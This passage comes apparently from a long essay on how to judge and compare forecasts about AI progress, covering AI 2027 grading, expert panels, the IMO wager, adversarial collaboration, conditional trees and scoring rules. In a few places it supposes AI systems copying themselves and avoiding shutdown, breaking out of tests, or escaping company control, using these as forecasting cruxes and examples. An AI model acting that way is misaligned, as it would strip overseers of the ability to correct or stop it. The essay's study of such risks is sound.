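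The project raised its estimate of the overall pace in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with about 75% as the working figure. For this second grade, the project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for tracking the current pace, but some of the improvement may come from the change in which predictions were graded. That choice also affects the forecast, since the automated coder arrives in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

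The scenario's narrative predictions are harder to grade than its numerical ones. Its leading American company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the project estimates the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI efforts in mid-2026, but the project has seen no sign of that. The scenario did better on the gap between Chinese and American models, predicting about six months when the Epoch index showed about four.

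FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is a second review of the scenario, but it is not fully independent because FutureSearch co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast and was its most cautious contributor. The review finds many parallels with real events, some of them specific. For example, in the scenario, training a model to write code and use the web also makes it good at hacking. Anthropic similarly described the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview as a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning.

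Other parallels are loose. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired in 2027. FutureSearch matches this to February 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused some of its demands. Matching this loose can find parallels for almost any long story, and FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details were right. It moved its own median date for a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

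### Medians that moved

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of those problems, appeared about a year after the paper.

One early success can't refute that forecast. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and events with a 6% chance do happen. But the panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon was also too low, as Mythos achieved within weeks most of the gain expected for 2026. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute itself concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates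 progress. The institute also found that by spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

Longer-range forecasts have moved much further. Sarma and colleagues report that between two AI Impacts surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five.

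Each year without AGI should, by itself, push the median date later, by a full year if the yearly chance of AGI is constant. Moving the date 13 years earlier would require major news, and ChatGPT did come out between the two surveys. When forecasts keep moving in the same direction, forecasters are probably reacting too little each time. The new dates could still be wrong, since none of these questions has resolved.

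A single wrong number can cause such an error, as it did in one of the most influential older forecasts. In 2020 Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities, based on how much computing power that might take. According to Scott Alexander's review of her model, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she did well on computing prices and company spending but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by less than 4 and the second by more than 240. She had based the 30% figure mainly on progress on an image-recognition task that had become easy, and progress at the frontier was much faster.

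### Forecasts of the research speed-up

METR's November 2026 report allows a first check of forecasts about how much AI speeds up its own development, such as Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also reports his private estimate that AI made research labour about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is consistent with the top of that range if labour and experiments matter equally, since the square root of 1.7 is about 1.3.

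Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a speed-up of 1.7 less than a 4% chance, so its Brier penalty is at least 0.92 if that was the actual speed-up, as Lifland and colleagues calculate. But the evidence is consistent with a speed-up anywhere from about 1.1 to 2, so Greenblatt may have been right, and the question should stay open.

Kokotajlo's older forecast now looks better than his newer one. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. The project later decided that the scenario was far ahead of reality on this measure, but METR then reported a factor of 1.7 in November. Mowshowitz places that finding several months ahead of the scenario, although it looks closer to being on schedule. If METR's evidence holds up, the forecasters abandoned a good forecast because of poor data about 2025.

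Formal forecasts of this quantity are scarce. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate if various hypothetical developments occurred. Nobody can score a prediction unless its condition comes true.

### Where the pattern breaks

Cautious forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, as Patel's pattern implies. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, where the less cautious forecasts from *AI 2027* and the 421 survey respondents both overestimated progress.

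Revenue is harder to reconcile with the pattern. Customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful, and revenue grew faster than even a very bullish group of forecasters expected. Second Thoughts suggests that both observations could be true because AI revenue is extraordinarily high for such a young technology but still low given the benchmark scores.

Some bullish forecasters overestimated revenue. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. In a two-year scorecard, an outside reviewer found revenue well behind the roughly $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched. The reviewer also marked as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. His predictions of automated AI research and an intelligence explosion remain open.

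Forecasters more consistently overestimated how strongly the public would react. The survey respondents expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's top problem as actually did. The AI Futures Project calls its prediction about public attention its biggest error, though it suspects it chose a poor measure. Predictions about governments have a less clear record. China hasn't merged its AI projects, but the US government's fight with Anthropic came earlier than anything similar in *AI 2027*.

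Forecast accuracy seems to depend as much on what is being forecast as on the forecaster's camp. Forecasters can extrapolate from a benchmark's past scores, and its scoring rule is fixed. They have much less to extrapolate from when predicting public reactions, and Epoch AI thinks poor data partly explains why they did worse on real-world effects.

### Jumps in other technologies

The record of sudden jumps in other technologies gives a starting point for estimating how likely one is in AI. In 2020 AI Impacts reported that it had searched 37 technological trends and found ten events that each moved some measure ahead by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the atomic bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier explosive. Huge jumps therefore do happen, but rarely. The list is a poor guide to how rare they are, because the researchers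 chose some of the technologies after people suggested them as examples of sudden change.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used product catalogues instead. They collected 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors and tracked numerical capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they found the level that only the best 1% of each year's products exceed, and they define the frontier as the best such level to date. They count an advance as substantial if the frontier improves by more than about 26% between consecutive observations.

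Progress came in short bursts. In a close study of 29 capabilities, 49 of the 63 bursts lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with a substantial advance, on average 79% of the total gain came in the first year. The 79% is high partly because the windows were chosen to start with a substantial advance.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tested whether the timing of advances was predictable, using 204 capabilities. For each test year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted a statistical model to data from earlier years only and used it to estimate each capability's probability of a substantial advance. One version used four facts about the frontier's history, including how fast it had recently moved and how long ago it last advanced. A second version added twenty facts about the market, such as competition between manufacturers and changes in ordinary products. Over the 19 years, each version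 made 2,393 predictions, and 262 advances occurred.

Adding market data made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored the models with and without this data by how often each gave a randomly chosen advance a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The market data lowered the score by 0.042 on average and lowered it in 15 of the 19 years. When the larger model gave an advance a 30% to 40% chance, one followed only 10% of the time.

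Their Brier scores, where lower is better, suggest that neither model predicted the timing of advances better than the base rate alone. Advances occurred in 10.9% of cases, so always forecasting 10.9% would have scored 0.0975. The simpler model scored 0.0980 and the larger one 0.1048. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, because nobody knew the base rate in advance. Once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall rate, they also found no clear link between the time since a capability's last advance and the chance of another.

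This is a reason to expect jumps but distrust precise dates for them, though the 10.9% doesn't apply to AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 26% in about six weeks, so AI would make a "substantial advance" every year. The study also lacked data on prices, sales and what buyers needed, which might predict advances better than catalogues do. AI forecasters have at least one such signal, which is company spending on computing power.

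### The limits of track records

Forecasters who grade themselves choose the questions, the scoring rule and which close calls to count, though publishing the grades lets readers dispute them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be very good for events that other people gave a 10% chance, and poor for events they thought nearly certain. Readers can't judge much about skill from the rate without knowing what probabilities other people gave the same events.

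Outside surveys also have problems. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its panel, noticed that one question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030. A panelist certain that 30% would choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, but that answer doesn't give the scenario a 30% chance of happening. The institute had already agreed to correct a related error in how it described the answers.

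Even honest scores on clear questions may rest on few independent outcomes. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

independent questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The AI Futures Project graded 15 predictions, all about the same industry in the same year. If the pairwise correlation between their results is 0.3, they provide about as much evidence as three independent predictions, though the true correlation may be higher.

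The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link in its 2022 tournament between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and how worried they were about the risks by 2100, so the results don't show whose long-run warnings to trust. But the test could easily have missed a modest link. If luck accounts for half of the variation in people's accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, which isn't statistically significant with 169 people.

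Another result from the tournament seems to support the sceptics. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best fifth of these predictors with the worst fifth. Among superforecasters, the best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors may understand their opponents' arguments better. A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those who held the most common view would have predicted the others well without understanding anyone's arguments.

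The resolved questions also test a different skill from the one in dispute. The rule that continued the trend beat most of the tournament's participants, but an intelligence explosion is by definition a break from the trend. A forecaster could win for years by extrapolating and have no special ability to predict when extrapolation will fail. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

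## Ways to compare forecasts before the event

Smaller events will happen before any intelligence explosion or disaster, but they can help to compare two rival forecasts only if the forecasts gave them different probabilities. As with a company's warning, each event multiplies the odds between the two views by the ratio of those probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If alarmed and sceptical forecasters both gave a new benchmark record a 90% chance, the ratio is 1, and the record is no reason to trust either side more, however impressive it is. A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, and a ratio of 4 is two bits.

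### The olympiad wager

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an event that would test their views on AI progress. Yudkowsky expected AI to become powerful abruptly, while Christiano expected a more gradual rise. They picked an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano set out the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave the medal an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest, so that it couldn't have trained on the problems.

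In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano later confirmed that the result counted. The medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's numbers as on Christiano's, so it doubles the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Someone who had put those odds at 1 to 9 should now put them at 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. To reach 9 to 1 from the original 1 to 9, the odds would have to grow 81-fold, which takes about seven independent events that each double them.

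Seven questions would be enough only if all seven events happened. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved by a factor of only 1.1 in Christiano's favour. He put the stakes at one bit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. If 16% is the right probability for each event, Yudkowsky would gain only about 0.05 bits per question on average, because most of the events wouldn't happen. He would then need nearly 130 questions to move the odds by a factor of 81. Two forecasters who gave each event probabilities of 80% and 20% would need five or six questions on average for the same shift.

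People can disagree completely about how a process ends and still expect much the same from the next few years. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for sharper disagreements. Yudkowsky named several things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model and a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. The second is close to Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a four-year doubling of output that comes before the first one-year doubling. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but the bet might not pay out until just before the end of the world.

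Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump to powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds. Few forecasters state their updates in advance, which makes it much harder to explain a result away afterwards.

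Christiano also said that the bet mostly tested an intuition, because he had never worked on theorem proving and had no trend to extrapolate. Little money had gone into the field, so he thought a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth where many companies compete. One commenter thought that shifting the odds by 2 to 1 was far too much, and Christiano agreed that nobody had to do so, since the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. If there is a one-in-three chance that their numbers reflect their general views of AI, and both views would otherwise have implied 12%, the likelihood ratio drops from 2 to 1.25 and the number of events needed rises from seven to twenty.

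The medal also depended on luck with the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated five problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. A typical olympiad has two hard problems, but this one had five within reach of existing systems and one far beyond them. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring. Epoch AI concludes that the medals showed better reliability but no new ability. The wager still counts in Yudkowsky's favour because he gave the event a higher probability in 2021, although by July 2025 the result added little new information.

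Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of an olympiad. No AI did so in 2025, but neither man could gain credit because Yudkowsky never gave a number for that question. If they had bet on it instead, the same contest would have slightly favored Christiano.

The bet's wording also caused trouble. The best-known version of the challenge required developers to release the AI's code before the contest, and Yudkowsky rejected this as an obstacle unrelated to ability. Traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later argued about whether a new model could win by solving the previous year's problems, and Christiano had to clarify that it couldn't. The two bettors agreed on the bet's purpose and it still needed this much clarification, so a question about an intelligence explosion will need more.

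### Adversarial collaboration

The two sides can work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the largest attempt so far to do this for AI risk. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were experts in the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

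The worried and sceptical groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions caused little of even this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

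Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%, but they differed on what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%, so much of their dispute about this century concerned timing.

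The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

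A hypothetical example shows why resolving a crux may close little of the gap between two forecasters. The alarmed forecaster gives the dangerous ability a 60% chance of appearing by 2030, and the sceptic gives it 10%.

| | Alarmed forecaster's chance of catastrophe | Sceptic's chance | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If the ability appears | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
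| If it does not appear | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points |

The gap nearly closes if the ability doesn't appear, but widens if it does, because the alarmed forecaster also becomes more alarmed. If both had given the ability the same chance of appearing, the gap would on average stay the same, unless their forecasts crossed. The result also depends on the unit, because in odds the two would move closer together either way. The alarmed forecaster's odds are about 25 times the sceptic's now, and would be 7 times if the ability appeared and 10 times if it didn't.

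A crux can also be useful to one person without closing the gap. Its value is the amount of uncertainty it is expected to remove:

value = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the present forecast, c is the chance that the crux happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts if it does and if it doesn't. The function H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25%. A reassuring event with a 20% chance would lower that forecast to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The formula gives this crux about 5% of the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the participants in each group had a question with 5% to 10% of the oracle's value.

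The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes concerned alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The economy and general progress in AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though they fill most public arguments about AI. Another year of benchmark scores therefore seems unlikely to bring the groups together.

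For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mainly treat such a change as a sign that their peers have learned something important. That is sensible, but it can leave everyone in a group waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

The sample was small, and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is larger than it would be between two randomly chosen forecasters. The study also predates METR's time horizons, the Hugging Face hack and any evidence of a research speed-up, so the participants' exact cruxes may be out of date. Anyone can still repeat the method or check the calculations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the code and each participant's conditional forecasts.

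### Conditional trees

A conditional tree connects several such questions in order, with later ones depending on the answers to earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has used expert forecasts to build trees of this kind for AI risk. In a small invented example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI progress will continue at double its old pace through 2027. If it does, the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 is 50%, and otherwise it is 10%. Disaster by 2030 has a 20% chance after full automation and a 2% chance without it.

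| Pace stays doubled | Research automated | Chance of this path | Chance of this path and disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 4.0% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.4% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 1.2% |
| No | No | 54% | 1.1% |
| Total | | 100% | 6.7% |

The tree lets evidence from 2027 change a 6.7% forecast about 2030. The chance of disaster rises to 11% if the pace stays doubled and falls to 3.8% if it doesn't. A critic can also dispute one branch at a time. LeCun would probably reject the 50%, while Narayanan might accept it and say that automation wouldn't lead to disaster so quickly.

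However, a tree with just ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 paths, and nobody has a considered opinion about most of them. People who build trees therefore leave out some connections between questions. This tree assumes that the pace in 2027 affects the risk only through automation. If rushed development also made companies careless, the tree would understate the risk.

### METR's conditional forecasts

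METR (2025) asked its 8 experts and 10 superforecasters a simpler set of conditional questions. The main question was about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. It would resolve yes if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

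| Forecast of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Given the condition, most of the disagreement disappears, almost entirely because the superforecasters move toward the experts, judging by the medians. Both groups thought that AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would tell them little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. When both sides expect an event, its likelihood ratio is close to one, so seeing it happen does little to settle their disagreement.

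The larger disagreement was about how an acceleration would affect the world. METR asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or global energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Many superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such events.

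So even a clear answer about whether AI research is speeding up might leave the two groups far apart on the danger. The wording may explain some of that gap, since the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The study had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger one. METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic doesn't resolve the question either, because the factor of 1.9 is well short of three and METR measured it on a benchmark index instead of effective compute.

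### Rewards for predicting other people's answers

Ordinary scoring rewards forecasters once the outcome is known. Questions about 2100 will be resolved too late for this to work, so researchers have looked for other ways to encourage careful answers.

In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and others proposed in 2021, forecasters earn points for predicting the median forecast of a second group of skilled forecasters, who are scored on predicting the first group's median. If the groups can't communicate, a forecaster's best guess about the other group's median may be the forecast that the evidence best supports. On questions that resolved, Karger and his co-authors found that people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right.

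Reciprocal scoring works badly when forecasters already know what the other group thinks. A forecaster who believes a disaster has a 30% chance, but knows that the others will say 2%, scores best by answering 2%. The forecaster may have good private evidence, perhaps from working at an AI company, but the scoring rule penalises an answer that reflects it. The method is therefore worst at finding a lone forecaster who has noticed something the rest have missed, and predicting a sudden shock might depend on such a forecaster.

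The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a different rule in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and also estimate how many others will give each answer. The rule then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log₂(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 30% of AI researchers say their company has lost control of a model in testing, and respondents on average predicted 15%. Those who said yes score 1 point, and those who said no score about −0.3, because 70% gave that answer and respondents had predicted 85%. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of these shares. Under Prelec's assumptions, people do best by answering honestly if they expect everyone else to do the same.

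The idea also helps with questions whose right answer only a minority knows. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that it isn't the capital expect many others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than respondents predict. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues reported that choosing such surprisingly popular answers led to about a fifth fewer errors than following the majority.

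The rule's assumptions are doubtful for AI forecasts. It requires respondents to start from the same general beliefs and to differ only because they have seen different evidence. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. An answer can be surprisingly common because a minority knows something, or because a close-knit group shares a mistake and outsiders underestimate how common it is. The truth serum encourages honest answers, which would be valuable in surveys of company staff, but those answers can still be wrong.

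### Coherence checks

Some forecasts contradict each other, and finding the contradiction doesn't require waiting for anything. The most useful rule connects a forecast with its conditional versions:

P(disaster) = P(crux) × P(disaster if crux) + P(no crux) × P(disaster if no crux)

The worried participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' example passes the test, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% comes to 25%. Someone would fail if they gave a disaster a 5% chance overall, but a 20% chance if AI automates AI research and a 50% chance that it will, because the automation scenario alone contributes 0.5 × 20%, or 10%.

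Simpler checks catch other errors. The chance that something happens by 2030 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2028, and a detailed scenario can't be more likely than any one of its steps. Adding details often makes a story feel more likely, although each one makes it less likely. Consistency is also somewhat related to accuracy. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found that giving more weight to people whose answers were consistent improved group forecasts.

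These checks work best on one person's forecasts. The median of a group's forecasts can break the rule even if every member obeys it, because the median on each question may come from a different person. A forecaster can also be consistent but wrong, since someone who gives every kind of AI disaster a zero chance would pass every test.

### Backtests

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past, using only information available at the time. Suppose that in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, one forecaster expected horizons to keep doubling every seven months and another expected them to double every four months. Their methods predict horizons of 146 and 285 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The four-month forecast is closer to the 320 minutes listed in METR's table.

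How strongly the result favours the faster rule depends on how much error each forecaster allowed for. If both expected their predictions to be off by about half a doubling, the ratio is about 12 to 1. If both allowed for a full doubling, it is less than 2 to 1. A correction that lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by a fifth and left the older model's unchanged would also reduce the 12-to-1 ratio to about 3.5 to 1. If a forecaster gives only a date or a trend line, without a range, the grader has to choose how much error to allow.

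A more serious weakness of the example is that the four-month rule comes from someone who already knew the outcome. Human forecasters can't forget what happened. An AI model whose training data stop at a known date comes closer to forecasting without hindsight, because researchers can ask it about later events. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with six models and 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026.

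The models were good at recognising how an advance might work. Given four possible technical approaches, GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time. But it was right only 49% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen, and it would have scored 57% by always answering no. All six models predicted dates that were too late, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4 and three years for the older GPT-4o.

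The choice of test cases may explain some of the error in forecasts that give late dates, although the lateness looks like the caution of human experts. Wu and colleagues could only ask for the dates of advances that had already happened. If a breakthrough is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten years, the best single guess is five years. If researchers test that guess only on breakthroughs that came within two years, it will be four years late on average, even though the forecaster did nothing wrong. Backtests of AI progress have the same problem when they use famous benchmarks that models went on to beat and leave out predicted abilities that never arrived.

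### Indicators chosen in advance

Governments often need a simpler tool, such as a list of warning signs that would make them reconsider their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues recommend, for example, that planners revisit any assumption of slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it does more than half of AI research. Setting the thresholds beforehand stops people from changing them when the results come in.

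A good indicator is one on which the two sides disagree, as these invented probabilities for the end of 2027 show.

| Possible observation | Alarmed view | Sceptical view | Shift in odds if it happens | Shift in odds if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI beats the best people on another benchmark | 95% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 for the alarmed | 2 to 1 for the sceptics |
| AI does over half of a company's research tasks | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 for the alarmed | 4 to 1 for the sceptics |
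| Progress runs at double its old pace for a year with no extra computing power | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 for the alarmed | 1.9 to 1 for the sceptics |

On these numbers, automating half of the research tasks would be only weak evidence for a sudden gain. Failing to reach that threshold would be fairly strong evidence against one, because people who expect a sudden gain would be surprised by the failure. Narayanan expects companies to automate many tasks without a matching gain in speed, so reaching the threshold would not necessarily count against his view. Sarma and colleagues also write that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. A threshold based on the pace of progress would distinguish the views better, though it is harder to measure.

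They doubt that any current indicator could distinguish between the forecasts of economic effects. People are adopting AI unusually fast, which suggests that the barriers to adoption are low. The lack of a visible effect in national statistics could reflect slow adoption or the usual delay before a new technology affects the economy. Both camps can explain both facts, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1.

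An indicator also has to keep its meaning until the deadline. Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about one version of a measuring system, including its tasks, harness and the computing power allowed per attempt. Forecasters who predict "human-level" performance should specify which people they mean, how expert those people are, and whether they get the same tools and time as the AI. They should also say what happens to the forecast if the test changes before the deadline, as METR's test has twice in 2026. One solution is to keep running the old version alongside the new one until the question resolves.

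Companies may also start to target a particular score once governments attach consequences to a measure. A firm that wants to avoid regulation could keep its score just below the threshold, and one that wants to attract investors could push its score above it. Using several indicators from different sources, and having someone outside the companies do the measuring, helps reduce this problem.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

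A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies built it into their shared plans, and each knew it would lose ground if it fell behind that rate. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI may have a similar effect by attracting money and talent.

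Warnings can make the danger they predict less likely. The worried participants who became less worried in 2023 changed their minds partly because others had begun to take the danger seriously. A pause such as OpenAI's two-week one in the summer of 2026 also makes forecasts harder to grade, because when an event doesn't arrive on time, the forecast may have been wrong or the pause may have delayed the event.

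A short pause in development affects whether a forecast is judged correct only when the result is close. If time horizons double every four months, losing two weeks would make the longest horizon at the deadline about 8% shorter, and losing six months would cut it to about a third. These are upper limits on the effect, since other companies can keep working and the paused company can use the time to prepare. A two-week pause in 2026 therefore does little to excuse a forecast that misses by a year.

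How a question is worded affects how much a pause can change its resolution. A question about the best publicly available model can resolve no because a company withheld a dangerous one. Asking about the best model in existence avoids this problem, but the judge then has to rely on what the company discloses. Forecasters who want credit for foreseeing an ability, whether or not a company releases it, should ask about the best model in existence and name an outside evaluator who will have access.

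Forecasters should also give probabilities for their conditions and for the event under each one. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 50% chance if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if the leading companies do, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall forecast is then 38%. If the companies slow down and the event doesn't happen, a judge can score the 10%, the 30% and the 38%, but not the 50%, because its condition wasn't met. If the forecaster had recorded only the 50%, the judge would have nothing to score. Separate forecasts are also more useful to governments, which want to know how much difference a policy would make.

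Setting untested forecasts aside creates a bias, however, because companies and governments are most likely to pause when the danger looks greatest. Suppose 30 of 100 similar situations would end in disaster if nobody intervened, and people intervene in 20 of those 30 and in 5 of the harmless ones. Of the 75 situations that remain, 10 end in disaster, or 13%. A forecaster who correctly said 30% every time would appear to have greatly overestimated the risk, even if those forecasts prompted the interventions.

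Judges can reduce this bias by looking at what led to each pause. If a company stops training because its agents broke out of a test, the breakout is itself a result that forecasters could have given a probability in advance. The pause alone is weaker evidence, because a company might stop after finding something alarming, because its lawyers told it to, or because looking careful is good for business. Seymour and Christiano would disagree about which reason is most likely.

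### Shocks without early signs

All these methods need something to observe before the main event, and some shocks may offer nothing. In a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger raised the possibility of an undiscovered algorithm that could do scientific reasoning as well as a person without enormous computing power. Until someone finds such an algorithm, benchmark scores could follow the same steady trend whether or not it exists.

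If so, the only evidence against the shock is that it hasn't happened yet, and this evidence builds up slowly. Suppose a sceptical view and an alarmed view start out equally credible, and the sceptical view gives a shock a 2% chance each year. The table shows how credible the alarmed view remains after a run of calm years.

| Calm years | Alarmed view said 20% a year | Alarmed view said 5% a year |
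| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 49% |
| 3 | 35% | 48% |
| 5 | 27% | 46% |
| 10 | 12% | 42% |

A calm 2027 would be very weak evidence against someone who gives a shock a 5% chance each year, and even ten calm years would only slightly favour the sceptical view. This is frustrating for sceptics, who may feel that people who forecast a shock are never held to account. Sceptics can reasonably ask these forecasters for a yearly probability, because it determines how strongly each calm year counts against them. They can also point out that a forecast of a shock without early signs gains no support when such signs appear.

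Kokotajlo's forecasts are much easier to test than forecasts about a hidden algorithm. He expects AI's contribution to research to grow visibly, at least inside the companies, before any explosion. Suppose his view gives a 90% chance that AI will speed up research by a factor clearly above 2 by the end of 2027, and the sceptics give it 30%. If that doesn't happen, the odds shift against his view by a factor of 7 in a single year, even if nobody has seen a shock.

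## How rivalry between the United States and China shapes the forecasts

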